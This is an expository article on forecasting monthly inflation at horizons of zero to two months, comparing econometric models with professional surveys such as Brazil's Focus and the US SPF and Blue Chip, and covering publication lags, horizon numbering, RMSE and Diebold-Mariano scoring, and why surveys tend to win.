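# Econometric models against professional surveys in forecasting inflation zero to two months ahead

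## What is being forecast, by whom, and how are forecasts scored?

A consumer price index measures what households pay for a representative basket of goods and services, and inflation is the percentage change in that index. Statistical offices take time to gather and process prices, so they publish each month's figure only after the month has ended. Banks, consultancies and other professionals forecast the figure before it is published, and several surveys collect their forecasts. Econometricians also forecast it, using statistical models. Any comparison between the two depends heavily on when each forecast was made, because a forecaster who waits one more week may have seen two more price indices.

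A *nowcast* is a forecast of inflation for a month that has begun, and may have ended, but whose price index has not yet been published. The horizon, h, is the number of months after the nowcast month, so h = 0 is the nowcast and h = 1 and h = 2 are forecasts for the next two months. *Headline* inflation covers the whole index, while *core* inflation excludes food and energy, whose prices vary most.

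### One month's index, from shop to publication

The Brazilian Institute of Geography and Statistics (IBGE) compiles Brazil's official index, the IPCA, which covers urban households that earn between one and forty times the minimum wage. According to IBGE's bulletin for July 2026, *Sistema Nacional de Índices de Preços ao Consumidor* (2026), price collectors visit a fixed quarter of the shops and service providers in each of four periods of about seven days. For July they collected prices from the 1st to the 30th, and IBGE published the index on the morning of 11 August. IBGE allows about eight business days between the end of collection and release. In *Harnessing Machine Learning for Real-Time Inflation Nowcasting*, Schnorrenberger, Schmidt and Moura (2024) put the average lag at seven business days from the end of the month, so the IPCA comes out around the 10th of the following month.

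The monthly rate is a weighted average of the price changes of its components:

$\pi_t = \sum_i \omega_{it}\,\pi_{it}$

Here $\pi_{it}$ is the price change of component $i$ in month $t$ and $\omega_{it}$ is its weight in the basket. Large movements in components can offset each other. In July 2026 the IPCA rose by 0.07%. Household electricity alone added 0.13 percentage points, while tomatoes, which were 29% cheaper than in June, subtracted 0.10. A forecaster's error on a single item can therefore be larger than the month's total inflation.

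They do have some price data to work with, though. Schnorrenberger and colleagues chart the price data released before the December 2022 IPCA. The table follows their chart and uses the usual publication lags to fill in the dates it omits.

| Date | What came out | Days before the December IPCA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December, then every Monday | Diesel, gasoline, ethanol and gas prices for the week before | 36 |
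| 8 and 9 December | Two other consumer price indices, IPC-S and Fipe, for the four weeks to 7 December | 33 and 32 |
| Around 10 December | IPCA for November | About 31 |
| 16 and 19 December | IPC-S and Fipe for the four weeks to 15 December | 25 and 22 |
| Between 19 and 23 December | IPCA-15 | 22 to 18 |
| Last week of December | IGP-M, a general price index | About two weeks |
| First days of January | IPC-S and Fipe for the four weeks to the end of December | About a week |
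| 10 January | IPCA for December | 0 |

The IPCA-15 is the index most similar to the target. It uses the same method as the IPCA, but its collection period runs from the 16th of one month to the 15th of the next, so it already includes prices from the first half of December. The other indices are less reliable guides. Fipe's index covers only the city of São Paulo. The IPC-S basket covers households in a slightly narrower range of incomes. The IGP-M gives 60% of its weight to producer prices, which move with the exchange rate far more than shop prices do.

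In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index (CPI) around the middle of the following month, so the May index appears in mid-June. *Nowcasting Inflation* (Knotek and Zaman, 2024) lists the data forecasters can see before then: daily oil prices, weekly gasoline prices, and monthly producer price series and surveys of manufacturers. Gasoline prices are volatile enough to drive much of the month-to-month movement in headline inflation, more than gasoline's share of spending would suggest. A second American measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), comes out around the end of the following month, after the CPI for the same month.

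Many American comparisons concern quarters. Statisticians average the three monthly price levels of a quarter, compare the result with the previous quarter's average, and annualise the change:

$\pi_T = 100\left[(P_T/P_{T-1})^4 - 1\right]$

Late in a quarter, some of that quarter's price data are therefore already public. The errors are also on a different scale from the Brazilian ones, because a miss of 0.1% in a quarter's average price level becomes about 0.4 percentage points once annualised.

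### Horizons that share a name and not a date

Researchers number forecast horizons differently, so the same label can refer to different horizons. Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos (2017), in *Real-time inflation forecasting with high-dimensional models*, use h = 1 for a forecast made five days before the IPCA is published and h = 2 for one made a month and five days before. Boaretto and Medeiros (2023), in *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning*, forecast on the last business day of each month and call their first horizon h = 0. Both first horizons are nowcasts of the same figure. If the nowcast is numbered h = 0, the 2017 paper's h = 1 and h = 2 become h = 0 and h = 1.

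Even after renumbering, the two are not equivalent. The last business day of the month falls about ten days before publication, and Garcia and colleagues' date falls five days before. The IPC-S and Fipe indices for the full month come out between those dates. That alone should make the later nowcast more accurate, whoever makes it.

Schnorrenberger and colleagues use a third system, which counts in quarters of a month. They nowcast on days 8, 15 and 22 and at the end of the month, and label these nowcasts 3/4, 2/4, 1/4 and 0. For December 2022, the four nowcasts came 33, 26, 19 and 10 days before the IPCA was published. The number of days to publication is the only scale that allows all these forecasts to be compared, because two forecasts labelled "h = 0" can differ by four weeks in how far ahead of publication they were made.

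### The surveys

| Survey | Who answers | How often | How near to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (Central Bank of Brazil) | More than 100 banks, asset managers, brokers, consultancies and other companies | Respondents can revise daily; report every Monday | Any distance, down to the last days |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, SPF (Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia) | About 40 forecasters | Quarterly | About two months before the quarter's last monthly CPI |
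| Blue Chip (private) | About 50 business economists | Monthly, over two days | For the last survey on a quarter, one to two weeks |
| Bloomberg (private) | Economists who follow the data release | Once for each release | Shortly before |

The *consensus* is the median or mean of the forecasts that a survey collects, and for the Focus survey it is usually the median. The central bank set up the survey in the late 1990s to support its inflation target. It screens institutions before they can take part, ranks them by past accuracy, and publishes separate figures for the best five. Respondents may enter a new forecast on any day, but Garcia and colleagues point out that many do so only on Fridays, because the report comes out on Mondays. A midweek consensus can therefore contain forecasts that are several days old.

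The American SPF is much older and slower. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, trace it to the last quarter of 1968; the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. Its respondents answer around the middle of each quarter, typically before the quarter's first monthly CPI is out, so its h = 0 is a whole quarter, most of it still unknown. Blue Chip also asks for quarterly inflation but collects four nowcasts of each quarter. For the second quarter, it collects them in April, May, June and July, and by July only the June CPI is missing. Blue Chip's consensus is the mean, whereas Knotek and Zaman use the median for the SPF to keep outliers from distorting it.

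When a series is later revised, it isn't always clear which version survey respondents are forecasting. Clements and colleagues note that the SPF doesn't tell respondents whether to forecast the first published figure or a revised one. Researchers have to choose which version to score forecasts against, and Knotek and Zaman use the third monthly estimate of the price indices.

### Errors, and how to compare them

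All the forecasts of Brazil's October 2026 IPCA gathered by Projeções Broadcast, a Brazilian counterpart of the Bloomberg survey, were too high. Prices had risen 0.82% in September (Moraes, 2026, *Inflação desacelera a 0,14% em outubro, com queda na conta de luz*), and the IPCA-15, published on 23 October, showed a rise of 0.32% (Ferraz, 2026, *Prévia da inflação desacelera para 0,32% em outubro*). The forecasts, gathered before the IPCA release, ranged from 0.18% to 0.40%, with a median of 0.25% (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *IPCA desacelera e fica em 0,14% em outubro, abaixo de previsões*). The IPCA figure released on 12 November was 0.14%.

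With the error defined as outcome minus forecast, the median forecast missed by −0.11 percentage points. This was a large error by the professionals' own standards, but smaller than the error from repeating September's figure (−0.68) or the IPCA-15 (−0.18). A single month cannot show which method is more accurate, so researchers average over many months.

The usual average is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. Over $T$ forecasts at horizon $h$,

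$\text{RMSE}_h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\pi_{t+h} - \hat\pi_{t+h|t}\right)^2}$

where $\hat\pi_{t+h|t}$ is the forecast made at time $t$. Squaring removes the sign and makes one large miss cost more than several small ones. In Garcia and colleagues' results for 2012 to 2015, the RMSE of the Focus median was 0.095 percentage points five days before publication, 0.183 a month earlier and 0.239 a month before that. The error nearly doubles over the first of those steps, which is why a model's score means little without the date of its forecasts.

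The *relative* RMSE is the model's RMSE divided by the survey's, so a figure below 1 means that the model did better. Some authors invert the ratio. Knotek and Zaman, for example, divide the survey's mean squared error by the model's, so a figure above 1 means that the model did better. A ratio of 2 on their scale is equivalent to a relative RMSE of about 0.71.

In an invented three-month example, a survey misses by 0.10, −0.05 and 0.08 points, and a model by 0.08, −0.06 and 0.09. The survey's squared errors are 0.0100, 0.0025 and 0.0064, with a mean of 0.0063 and a root of 0.079. The model's are 0.0064, 0.0036 and 0.0081, with a mean of about 0.0060 and a root of 0.078. The relative RMSE, calculated before rounding, is 0.98, which slightly favors the model. However, the model was further from the truth in two of the three months, and the two mean absolute errors are equal. The model's advantage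 in RMSE comes entirely from the first month, when the survey made the largest error in the example.

The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether such a gap is more than luck. It takes the difference between the two forecasts' losses in each month and averages it:

$\bar d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[g(e^{\text{model}}_t) - g(e^{\text{survey}}_t)\right]$

Here $e_t$ is a forecast error and $g$ is the loss, usually the square. The test then divides $\bar d$ by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. In a large sample, a result beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the invented case, the monthly differences are −0.0036, 0.0011 and 0.0017. Their mean is −0.00027 and its standard error is 0.0017, so the statistic is about −0.16, well short of the threshold. If the errors continued in the same pattern, a 2% advantage would take about 450 months,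 or nearly 38 years, to become significant.

Real samples are often short. Garcia and colleagues had 48 forecasts at each horizon. Knotek and Zaman report separate results for the twelve quarters from 2020 to 2022 but do not test them for significance because they considered the sample too small. A non-significant result in data like these is weak evidence that the model and the survey are equally good, since the sample may be too short to detect a difference.

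### What anyone could have known on the day

These scores don't help if the model used data that did not yet exist on the supposed forecast date. Garcia and colleagues call a forecast *real-time* when it uses only information available to the econometrician at that moment. The *information set* for a given day is everything a forecaster could have used then. For a comparison to be fair, the model and the survey forecasters must have the same information set.

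Ignoring publication lags is the most obvious way to break the rule. A nowcast made on the 15th of the month cannot use an IPCA-15 that comes out between the 19th and the 23rd, so Schnorrenberger and colleagues exclude that index from their equations for days 8 and 15 and include it from day 22. Revisions are harder to deal with. Boaretto and Medeiros built their data to approximate what was known at each date, but they could not get the first releases of some activity series, including industrial production, so they used later versions. This probably matters little for nowcasts, because Schnorrenberger and colleagues found no significant correlation between activity indicators of this kind and monthly inflation, and dropped them.

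The choice of model can also introduce hindsight. Garcia and colleagues averaged the forecasts of the best-performing models, and acknowledged that they needed the forecast errors to identify them. As a check, they chose the models using the first 36 months and scored the average on the last 12.

The timing of the survey also affects the comparison. The SPF comes out about a week after its respondents answer, so a model run on the release day has an extra week of gasoline prices. Knotek and Zaman run their model with the data respondents had. Studies of Brazil can use either the *available survey*, which is the latest consensus already published when the model runs, or the *ex-post survey*, which is the consensus of the forecasts respondents held on that same day. Boaretto and Medeiros treat the ex-post survey as public only in the following week, while Schnorrenberger and colleagues put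 the delay for the central bank's daily statistics at one business day.

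## Why did surveys become the standard that models must beat?

New inflation models are now expected to forecast better than surveys of professional forecasters. This convention rests largely on American studies published between 2007 and 2013, which tested forecasts of inflation over a whole quarter or year. None tested forecasts of a single month's index in the weeks before its release. How far their findings apply to horizons of zero to two months therefore depends on what the surveys forecast more accurately, and which models they were compared with.

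### A year ahead

Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, compared four families of forecast:

- Time-series models forecast inflation from its own past. The benchmark, an ARMA(1,1) model, uses the latest quarter's inflation and the latest forecast error.
- Phillips-curve regressions add a measure of economic activity, such as GDP growth or unemployment.
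- Term-structure models add interest rates on bonds of different maturities, since bond yields ought to reflect the inflation that investors expect.
- The surveys were the SPF, the Livingston survey (economists, twice a year) and the Michigan survey (households).

The comparison covered thirty models and nine survey forecasts of inflation over the next four quarters. Each of the three surveys was entered once unadjusted and twice with a correction for past bias. The table shows each forecast's RMSE divided by the ARMA benchmark's, so a lower figure means a more accurate forecast, for surveys as well as models.

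| Forecast | Headline CPI, 1985–2002 | Headline CPI, 1995–2002 | Core CPI, 1985–2002 | PCE, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best time-series model | 1.000 | 0.764 | 0.819 | 0.945 |
| Best Phillips-curve model | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.862 | 1.027 |
| Best term-structure model | 1.091 | 1.010 | 0.945 | 1.018 |
| SPF | 0.779 | 0.861 | 0.691 | 1.199 |
| Livingston | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.655 | 1.082 |
| Michigan | 0.902 | 0.862 | 1.185 | 1.217 |

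The best model in each family was chosen in hindsight, which favors the models. Even so, the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) had an error of about 0.89 percentage points on headline inflation from 1985, against 1.14 for the benchmark. The best Phillips-curve model's root mean squared error was about 1.26 times the SPF's. Household forecasts also beat every Phillips-curve and term-structure model on headline inflation, which suggests that surveys don't win purely through expertise.

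One time-series model, which switches between a more and a less persistent pattern of inflation, did beat the SPF on headline inflation from 1995. But a forecaster at the time would have had no reason to pick it. Ang and colleagues ranked the forecasts each quarter by their record up to then, and the SPF came first for CPI inflation every time.

The surveys were less accurate than the competing forecasts of PCE inflation because respondents were forecasting the CPI. The CPI rose by an average of 3.1% a year from 1986 to 2002, while the PCE index rose by 2.6%, so a good forecast of CPI inflation would be about half a point too high for PCE inflation.

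Ang and colleagues tested whether combining forecasts could match the surveys, as it should if surveys win only because they pool many people's information. They tried the mean, the median and three regressions that set weights by past accuracy. For headline inflation from 1995, the SPF alone scored 0.861 (lower is better), compared with 0.873 for the best weighted combination and 0.998 for the mean of all the forecasts. A regression that combined the SPF with the best model from each other family gave the SPF a weight of about 0.8. Combining helped a little for core inflation, where the best weighted combination scored 0.658 and the SPF 0.699. Correcting the surveys for past bias made the CPI forecasts worse in nearly every case.

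The surveys did this with older information. The models used data up to the end of the quarter, whereas SPF respondents had answered in the middle of it. The Phillips-curve models also used revised activity figures that no forecaster had at the time. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), revisions are much less of a problem for inflation than for GDP growth, but a model that predicts inflation from GDP growth still benefits from revised GDP data.

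The result depends on the period. The Livingston survey goes back far enough to test earlier years, and from 1960 to 1985 its error was about 5% larger than the benchmark's. This agrees with the older studies that the economist Dean Croushore reviewed in 1998, in which surveys did rather badly against models. From 1986 to 2002 the Livingston error was 21% smaller than the benchmark's. Perhaps the professionals noticed that inflation had become calmer before the models' estimates reflected it. Ang and colleagues checked this by re-estimating the simpler models on only the latest ten years of data. Several models improved in the later sample, but the surveys still predicted headline inflation more accurately.

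All of this concerns inflation over the following year. It says almost nothing about the quarter in which the respondents are answering.

### The current quarter

*Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010) compares the SPF with two very simple forecasts, separately for each quarter from the third quarter of 1995 to the first quarter of 2010. One forecast repeats the latest published quarterly rate. The other is the median of the last 20 quarterly rates, which cover five years. The figures are mean absolute errors in annualised percentage points.

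| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | Four quarters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF median | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| Median of the last 20 quarters | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| Latest rate repeated | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.03 |

In forecasts of the current quarter, made about two months before the quarter's last monthly CPI comes out, the SPF's error was 39% smaller than the five-year median's, a highly significant difference. For the next quarter, the advantage was only 1%, indistinguishable from zero. The SPF still beat the forecast that repeats the latest rate, but mainly because American inflation had become erratic after 2000 and one quarter's rate was a poor guide to the next.

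The SPF had smaller current-quarter errors than the five-year median in each part of the sample, but the gap varied. From 1995 to 2000 the errors were 0.52 for the SPF and 0.87 for the median. From 2001 to 2005 they were 1.00 and 1.18, a difference that could be due to chance. From 2006 to early 2010 they were 1.22 and 2.52. This period includes the fourth quarter of 2008, when prices fell at an annualised rate of 9.2%, a drop that a median of the past five years could not predict.

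Five SPF members answered every survey in that last period, and their average errors for the current quarter ran from 1.06 to 2.32 points. The consensus was more accurate than four of them, and all five were more accurate than the five-year median.

A current quarter sounds like a much longer horizon than zero to two months, but the two are nearly the same thing. Take the first quarter of a year. Because quarterly inflation compares three-month averages, it is, before annualising and to a close approximation, a weighted sum of five monthly rates:

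$\pi_{Q1} \approx \tfrac{1}{3}\pi_{Nov} + \tfrac{2}{3}\pi_{Dec} + \pi_{Jan} + \tfrac{2}{3}\pi_{Feb} + \tfrac{1}{3}\pi_{Mar}$

When SPF respondents answer, the November and December figures are already public, so they have to forecast January (h = 0), February (h = 1) and March (h = 2). Of the weight on these three months, half falls on January, a third on February and a sixth on March. For the following quarter, two-thirds of the weight falls on April, May and June, which are three to five months ahead.

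So the SPF's clear win in the current quarter combines horizons of zero to two months, with more weight on the nowcast. The professionals have no advantage in the next quarter, which suggests that their edge fades within a few months. The quarterly figures can't show whether it is already gone two months ahead.

Both simple forecasts are also at a disadvantage because they use only completed quarterly rates and ignore what November and December have already contributed to the new quarter. Suppose prices rise by an extra 0.5% in December. By the same formula, two-thirds of that, 0.33%, goes into the first quarter's rate, which adds about 1.3 points once annualised. Anyone who has read the December release can include this with simple arithmetic. The SPF's advantage over the five-year median averages 0.56 points, and some of it must come from this adjustment.

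### The glide path

*Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013), a chapter in a handbook of economic forecasting, makes the broadest case for surveys. It compares a large set of old and new methods, including Phillips-curve models and DSGE models, which derive the behavior of the whole economy from assumptions about households and firms. Judgemental survey forecasts beat the models, often by a wide margin.

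Their explanation for the ranking is that a good inflation forecast must start from a good nowcast and then settle towards an average level that moves slowly over the years. They concluded that a survey's long-run forecast is a good measure of that level. Their benchmark model already allowed for the slow-moving average, since it forecast the gap between inflation and that average instead of inflation itself.

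Faust and Wright then threw away everything in the survey except its two ends, the forecast for the current quarter and the long-run forecast, and joined them with a smooth *glide path*. One way to draw such a path is to close a fixed share of the gap each quarter:

$f_k = L + \rho^k (N - L)$

Here $N$ is the survey's nowcast, $L$ its long-run forecast, $k$ the number of quarters ahead and $\rho$ the share of the gap between $N$ and $L$ that remains after each quarter. Suppose the survey puts inflation at 4.0% in the current quarter and 2.0% in the long run, and half the gap remains after each quarter. The forecasts for the next three quarters are then 3.0%, 2.5% and 2.25%.

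A forecaster with no nowcast uses the same formula but starts from last quarter's published rate, say 2.4%, and gets 2.2% and 2.1% for the next two quarters. If inflation turns out to be 3.1% next quarter, this forecast misses by 0.9 points, while the one that starts from a nowcast misses by 0.1. Both forecasters have the same long-run view, so the whole difference comes from the starting point.

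Faust and Wright found that the glide path was competitive with the actual survey forecasts, so it did about as well as the models or better. The path includes no judgment about the next quarter or the one after. If it nearly matches forecasters who do make such judgments, those judgments can't be adding much accuracy. That leaves the nowcast, which matters most in the first quarter or two, and the long-run forecast, which matters more as the path approaches it. *Forecasting for monetary policy* also treats the nowcast as the starting point for later projections.

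This does not carry over fully to monthly inflation in Brazil, because quarterly averages smooth out much of the noise in monthly rates. A forecaster who had nowcast the IPCA for September 2026 perfectly and drawn a smooth path towards the long-run average would have missed October's sharp slowdown. For h = 1 and h = 2, knowing that an electricity tariff will fall next month may improve the forecast more than knowing this month's exact inflation rate.

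### The Federal Reserve staff

The most demanding American benchmark comes from a single institution, the Federal Reserve Board, whose staff prepare a forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The document containing the forecast was called the Greenbook until 2010 and has been called the Tealbook since. The staff use a large econometric model as one tool among several and adjust the results by judgement. The Federal Reserve keeps each forecast secret for about five years, so it can serve as a benchmark only in retrospect.

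Faust and Wright's earlier *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset* (2009) used an unusual archive in which the Federal Reserve staff had stored the database behind each of their forecasts, so the models could use the same vintages of data that the staff had. The study covers 145 Greenbooks from March 1980 to December 2000, with an average of 67 data series in each. The best models that drew on all those series forecast inflation better than models that used only past inflation, but the staff's forecasts were more accurate than both.

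The economist Christopher Sims had suggested that the staff forecast better than the models only because they knew more about the present. The staff estimate the current quarter carefully, for instance by reproducing the steps that statisticians use to compile the official figures, and they allow for temporary events such as hurricanes and dock strikes. Faust and Wright tested Sims's idea by giving the models the staff's forecasts as if they were data. A model could then start from the staff's figure for the current quarter, or even from their figures for the next three quarters, and forecast only what came after.

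The staff's advantage in forecasting GDP growth vanished once the models were given an estimate for the current quarter. But contrary to Faust and Wright's guess, the staff's inflation forecasts generally remained better than the models', often by a substantial margin, even when the models were given the staff's forecasts up to three quarters ahead.

This seems to conflict with the glide path, which implies that a forecast needs little more than a good starting point and a good endpoint. The models probably had the first but not the second. Their data began in 1960, and an autoregression fitted to such a sample pulls its forecasts towards an average that includes the high inflation of the 1970s. Some of the models avoided that pull, but they still had to infer the long-run level from past inflation, whereas the glide path takes it from a survey. If that is right, the starting point explains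 much of a survey's accuracy in the first months and progressively less after that.

The staff's lead has since faded. Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that staff forecasts of inflation were considerably more accurate than private ones. D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information*, extended the comparison with the SPF to the end of 2001 and reported that the advantage had eroded. In the most recent comparison, *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (2026), Chudik and Martínez García matched 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with the Blue Chip consensus of the same month. For CPI inflation over the next four quarters, the mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for Blue Chip, even though Blue Chip respondents had often answered a few days earlier.

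The staff did better in the early part of that sample, and Blue Chip has generally done better since the early 2000s. Blue Chip also made smaller errors when inflation came in far above forecast. A simple average of the two had an error of 1.54, slightly lower than either alone. A benchmark's standing can therefore change within a couple of decades, as the Livingston survey's did in the other direction.

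### Did the models lose for want of data?

Most of the models in these comparisons used quarterly or at best monthly data, while the professionals could check the price of gasoline on the day they made their forecasts. Better data may explain why the surveys won, but a model with the same data would not necessarily have matched them.

A lack of recent data doesn't explain well why models lost at forecasting inflation a year ahead. Ang and colleagues' models used later data than the survey respondents had, as well as revised figures, but were still less accurate. Faust and Wright's models used dozens of series from the same day as the staff forecast, and then the staff's own forecasts for the coming quarters, and they lost too. Adding last week's gasoline prices would hardly have helped. At that horizon, the models seem to have lacked a good estimate of where inflation was heading in the long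 run.

For the current quarter, however, the competing forecasts in Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's comparison used no information about the quarter, not even the monthly figures already public. The survey's 39% lead over a five-year median is therefore good evidence that professionals use the news of the past few weeks, but weak evidence that they use it better than a model could. Faust and Wright's 2013 comparison was much broader, but quarterly models still forecast the current quarter from data that end with the previous one, while survey respondents make their forecasts partway through the quarter.

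The presumption in favor of surveys is therefore strongest at the shortest horizons, where it has been tested least. Some later work supports the suspicion that much of the surveys' lead came from data the models lacked. *Nowcasting US Headline and Core Inflation* added daily oil prices and weekly gasoline prices to a small model, and its nowcasts of headline CPI inflation beat those of both the SPF and Blue Chip.

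## What do survey respondents know and do that a model does not?

Economists usually think survey respondents have more than just fresher public data. Boaretto and Medeiros write that the Focus survey "may contain private information that is not available to the econometrician". They also cite Faust and Wright's view that professionals add expert judgement to econometric models of their own. Which explanation is right matters to a model builder, who can try to buy missing data but would find judgement much harder to put into a model.

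Surveys have four possible advantages over a model. Respondents may hold private information, use public facts that are hard to include in a regression, or judge that an old relation between two series no longer holds. The consensus also averages many people's errors, so it can beat a model even if no single respondent does.

### The four advantages, case by case

Private information may come from a firm's own price collectors, from data it buys, or from people it can ask. A case involving such contacts came to light in February 2024. Owners' equivalent rent, the largest single component of the CPI, estimates what American homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. In January 2024 it rose by the most since April 2023. Analysts quoted by MNI, a financial news service, looked for reasons in public details such as a generous seasonal factor, strong rents in the South and a change in sampling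 the year before. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that two weeks after the release, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics emailed people he addressed as "Super Users" about the weights of single-family detached homes.

The bureau called the email a mistake and denied keeping any such list (Saraiva and Curran, 2024). But in April, BNN Bloomberg (2024) described records showing that the economist had corresponded with JPMorgan, BlackRock, hedge funds and others. When one user asked to join the list, he agreed within minutes. Quartz noted that most of the questions concerned the shelter and used-car calculations, and that at least once he gave out a detail of the used-car index that was not yet public. Such details can help with the next month's forecast. Someone who knew that the weights had changed could better judge whether January's jump in rents would be repeated in February.

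Survey respondents can account for an announced electricity tariff more easily than a regression can. Before each month begins, Brazil's regulator announces whether household bills will carry a surcharge. If electricity makes up 4% of the basket and the end of a surcharge cuts bills by 5%, the IPCA will be 0.20 percentage points lower than otherwise. Respondents can calculate this effect by hand, and it is about twice the Focus median's typical error five days before publication. A regression on past inflation has no term for the announcement, and adding last month's electricity price doesn't help much because the news concerns next month's. The same applies to an announced rise in sales taxes. Clements (2010), in *Why are survey forecasts superior to model forecasts?*, points out that a quarter with such a tax rise may be easier than usual to predict, even though inflation departs from its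 trend.

Changes in how statisticians compile an index can matter as much. During the US government shutdown of October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect rents, so it carried the old ones forward. This froze the two rent indices in October and probably made housing inflation look cooler for several months afterwards, according to Graham in *April Housing Inflation Data Fills in The Dots That Went Missing*. The two indices make up about a third of the CPI, so if rents would otherwise have risen by 0.25%, the freeze left the CPI about 0.08% lower. The bureau prices each home in its sample every six months, so the missing increase was due to reappear in April 2026. A forecaster who had read the bureau's notes could add it by hand. No regression could have estimated the effect, because the data contained no earlier case.

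Survey respondents can also judge whether an old relation still holds. In late 2023, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the professional forecasters it surveys how they work. *Forecast processes and methodologies* (ECB, 2024) reports that 77% of those who answered the question said the reliability of some indicators had changed since the inflation surge that began in 2021. They now trust gas prices, producer prices and supply-chain measures more, and wages, oil prices and measures of spare capacity less. A regression fitted to twenty years of data would still give wages roughly their old weight.

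A given percentage rise in crude oil raises pump prices by more when crude is already expensive, because tax and other fixed costs are then a smaller share of the price. Suppose a litre of fuel costs €1.40, of which €1.00 is tax and other fixed costs and €0.40 is crude. A 10% rise in crude raises the pump price by 2.9%. If crude has already doubled to €0.80, the same 10% rise adds 4.4%. A regression with one fixed coefficient on oil will be wrong in at least one of these situations. About a quarter of the ECB's respondents said that they adjust for this.

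Averaging needs no special knowledge at all. Suppose that each forecaster's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The mean squared error of an average of $k$ forecasts is then

$\text{MSE}(k) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right] = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}$

The term $\rho\sigma^2$ is the error that the forecasters share, and averaging cannot remove it. The other term shrinks as more forecasters join. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the formula also holds when forecasters differ in skill, if $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ are suitable averages and one averages over all possible groups of size $k$.

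They applied it to SPF forecasts made between 1968 and 2023 of the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. At the shortest horizon they estimated $\rho$ at 0.58. The average of five forecasters' predictions had 66% of the mean squared error of a single forecaster's, and the average of fifteen had 61%, so the RMSE was about 19% and 22% lower. Adding more forecasters soon helps very little. Going from ten to eleven reduces the mean squared error only 1.8% as much as going from one to two. If the same holds in Brazil, the consensus of the Focus survey's hundred or so respondents is barely more accurate than that of ten typical respondents.

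### What a gap in accuracy implies

When a survey beats a model, it is tempting to read the gap as the value of what respondents know. Under strict assumptions, that is correct. Let the model's information set be $\Omega_M$, and let the experts' set, $\Omega_E$, contain all of it and something more. Both sides use what they have as well as possible, so each forecast is the expected value of inflation given the information: $f_M = E[\pi\mid\Omega_M]$ and $f_E = E[\pi\mid\Omega_E]$. The model's error then splits into two parts:

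$\pi - f_M = (\pi - f_E) + (f_E - f_M)$

The first bracket is the experts' own error. The second is the correction that their extra information makes to the model's forecast. The two are uncorrelated. If the correction helped to predict the experts' error, they could have used it to forecast better, and by assumption they have already used everything. Squaring and averaging therefore leaves no cross term:

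$\text{MSE}_M - \text{MSE}_E = \text{Var}(f_E - f_M)$

If a model has an RMSE of 0.12 percentage points and experts have an RMSE of 0.10, their mean squared errors differ by 0.0144 − 0.0100 = 0.0044, and the square root of that is 0.066. The experts' extra information typically moves the forecast by about 0.066 points, much more than the 0.02-point difference between the RMSEs, and accounts for 31% of the model's mean squared error.

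These assumptions are easy to check because both forecasts are on record. If the assumptions hold, the typical difference between the forecasts should also be 0.066 points. If it were 0.09 instead, the experts' errors would have to be correlated with the difference, and the experts would have done better to move about 23% of the way towards the model's forecast. That would mean they had not used all the information in the model, and the formula would no longer measure what they know.

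The gap in accuracy between a survey and a model is an imperfect measure of what respondents know that the model does not. A model fitted to a short sample has imprecise coefficients, which add to its error and make the experts look better informed than they are. Inattention and anchoring among respondents have the opposite effect. A model with a hundred series probably also uses some that no respondent has looked at. The gap then reflects only the difference between what each side has that the other lacks, so two forecasts could have the same RMSE and still rest on very different information. And if the experts answered a week after the model ran, their extra information may be only a week of news.

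The formula also requires that experts report the mean of the outcomes they consider possible. In 2023, only 46% of the ECB's respondents said they do, down from 75% in 2008, while 23% said they report the most likely value and 20% the median. The three measures differ when risks are lopsided, for instance when a drought might push food prices up sharply but nothing comparable could push them down.

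Short samples make the estimate very uncertain. Garcia and colleagues had 48 months of data. With that many months, and errors that are normally distributed and independent from month to month, a measured gap of 0.0044 has a standard error of about 0.0021. The 95% interval for the extra information is about 0.02 to 0.09 points, so it could be trivial or nearly as large as the experts' error.

Averaging may be the most serious complication, because a consensus combines forecasts from people with different information. Suppose forty forecasters each have an RMSE of 0.12, the same as the model. With the correlation of 0.58 that Diebold and colleagues estimated, their average would have an RMSE of 0.092, which is lower than the experts' 0.10 in the example, even though no respondent forecasts better than the model. The correlation is probably higher just before an IPCA release, when everyone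 has seen the same price indices, but anything below about 0.69 would be enough to produce the whole gap between 0.12 and 0.10.

The respondents' knowledge may still be real. Their errors may differ because each of them knows something the others don't, or because each makes different mistakes. Averaging helps in both cases, so we can't tell from the consensus error alone which explanation is right.

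### How forecasters say they work

Tom Stark of the Philadelphia Fed asked the SPF panel about their forecasting methods in a special survey, which he summarised in 2013. *Macroeconomic Persistence and Forward Information* (Goldstein and Gorodnichenko, 2019) reports that 80% described their method as a model combined with subjective adjustment. A common technique is the *add factor*, a number that the forecaster adds to the result of a fitted equation to account for something the equation leaves out. If the equation gives 0.30% inflation for the month and the forecaster expects a tariff cut to take off 0.20 percentage points, the add factor is −0.20 and the forecast is 0.10%.

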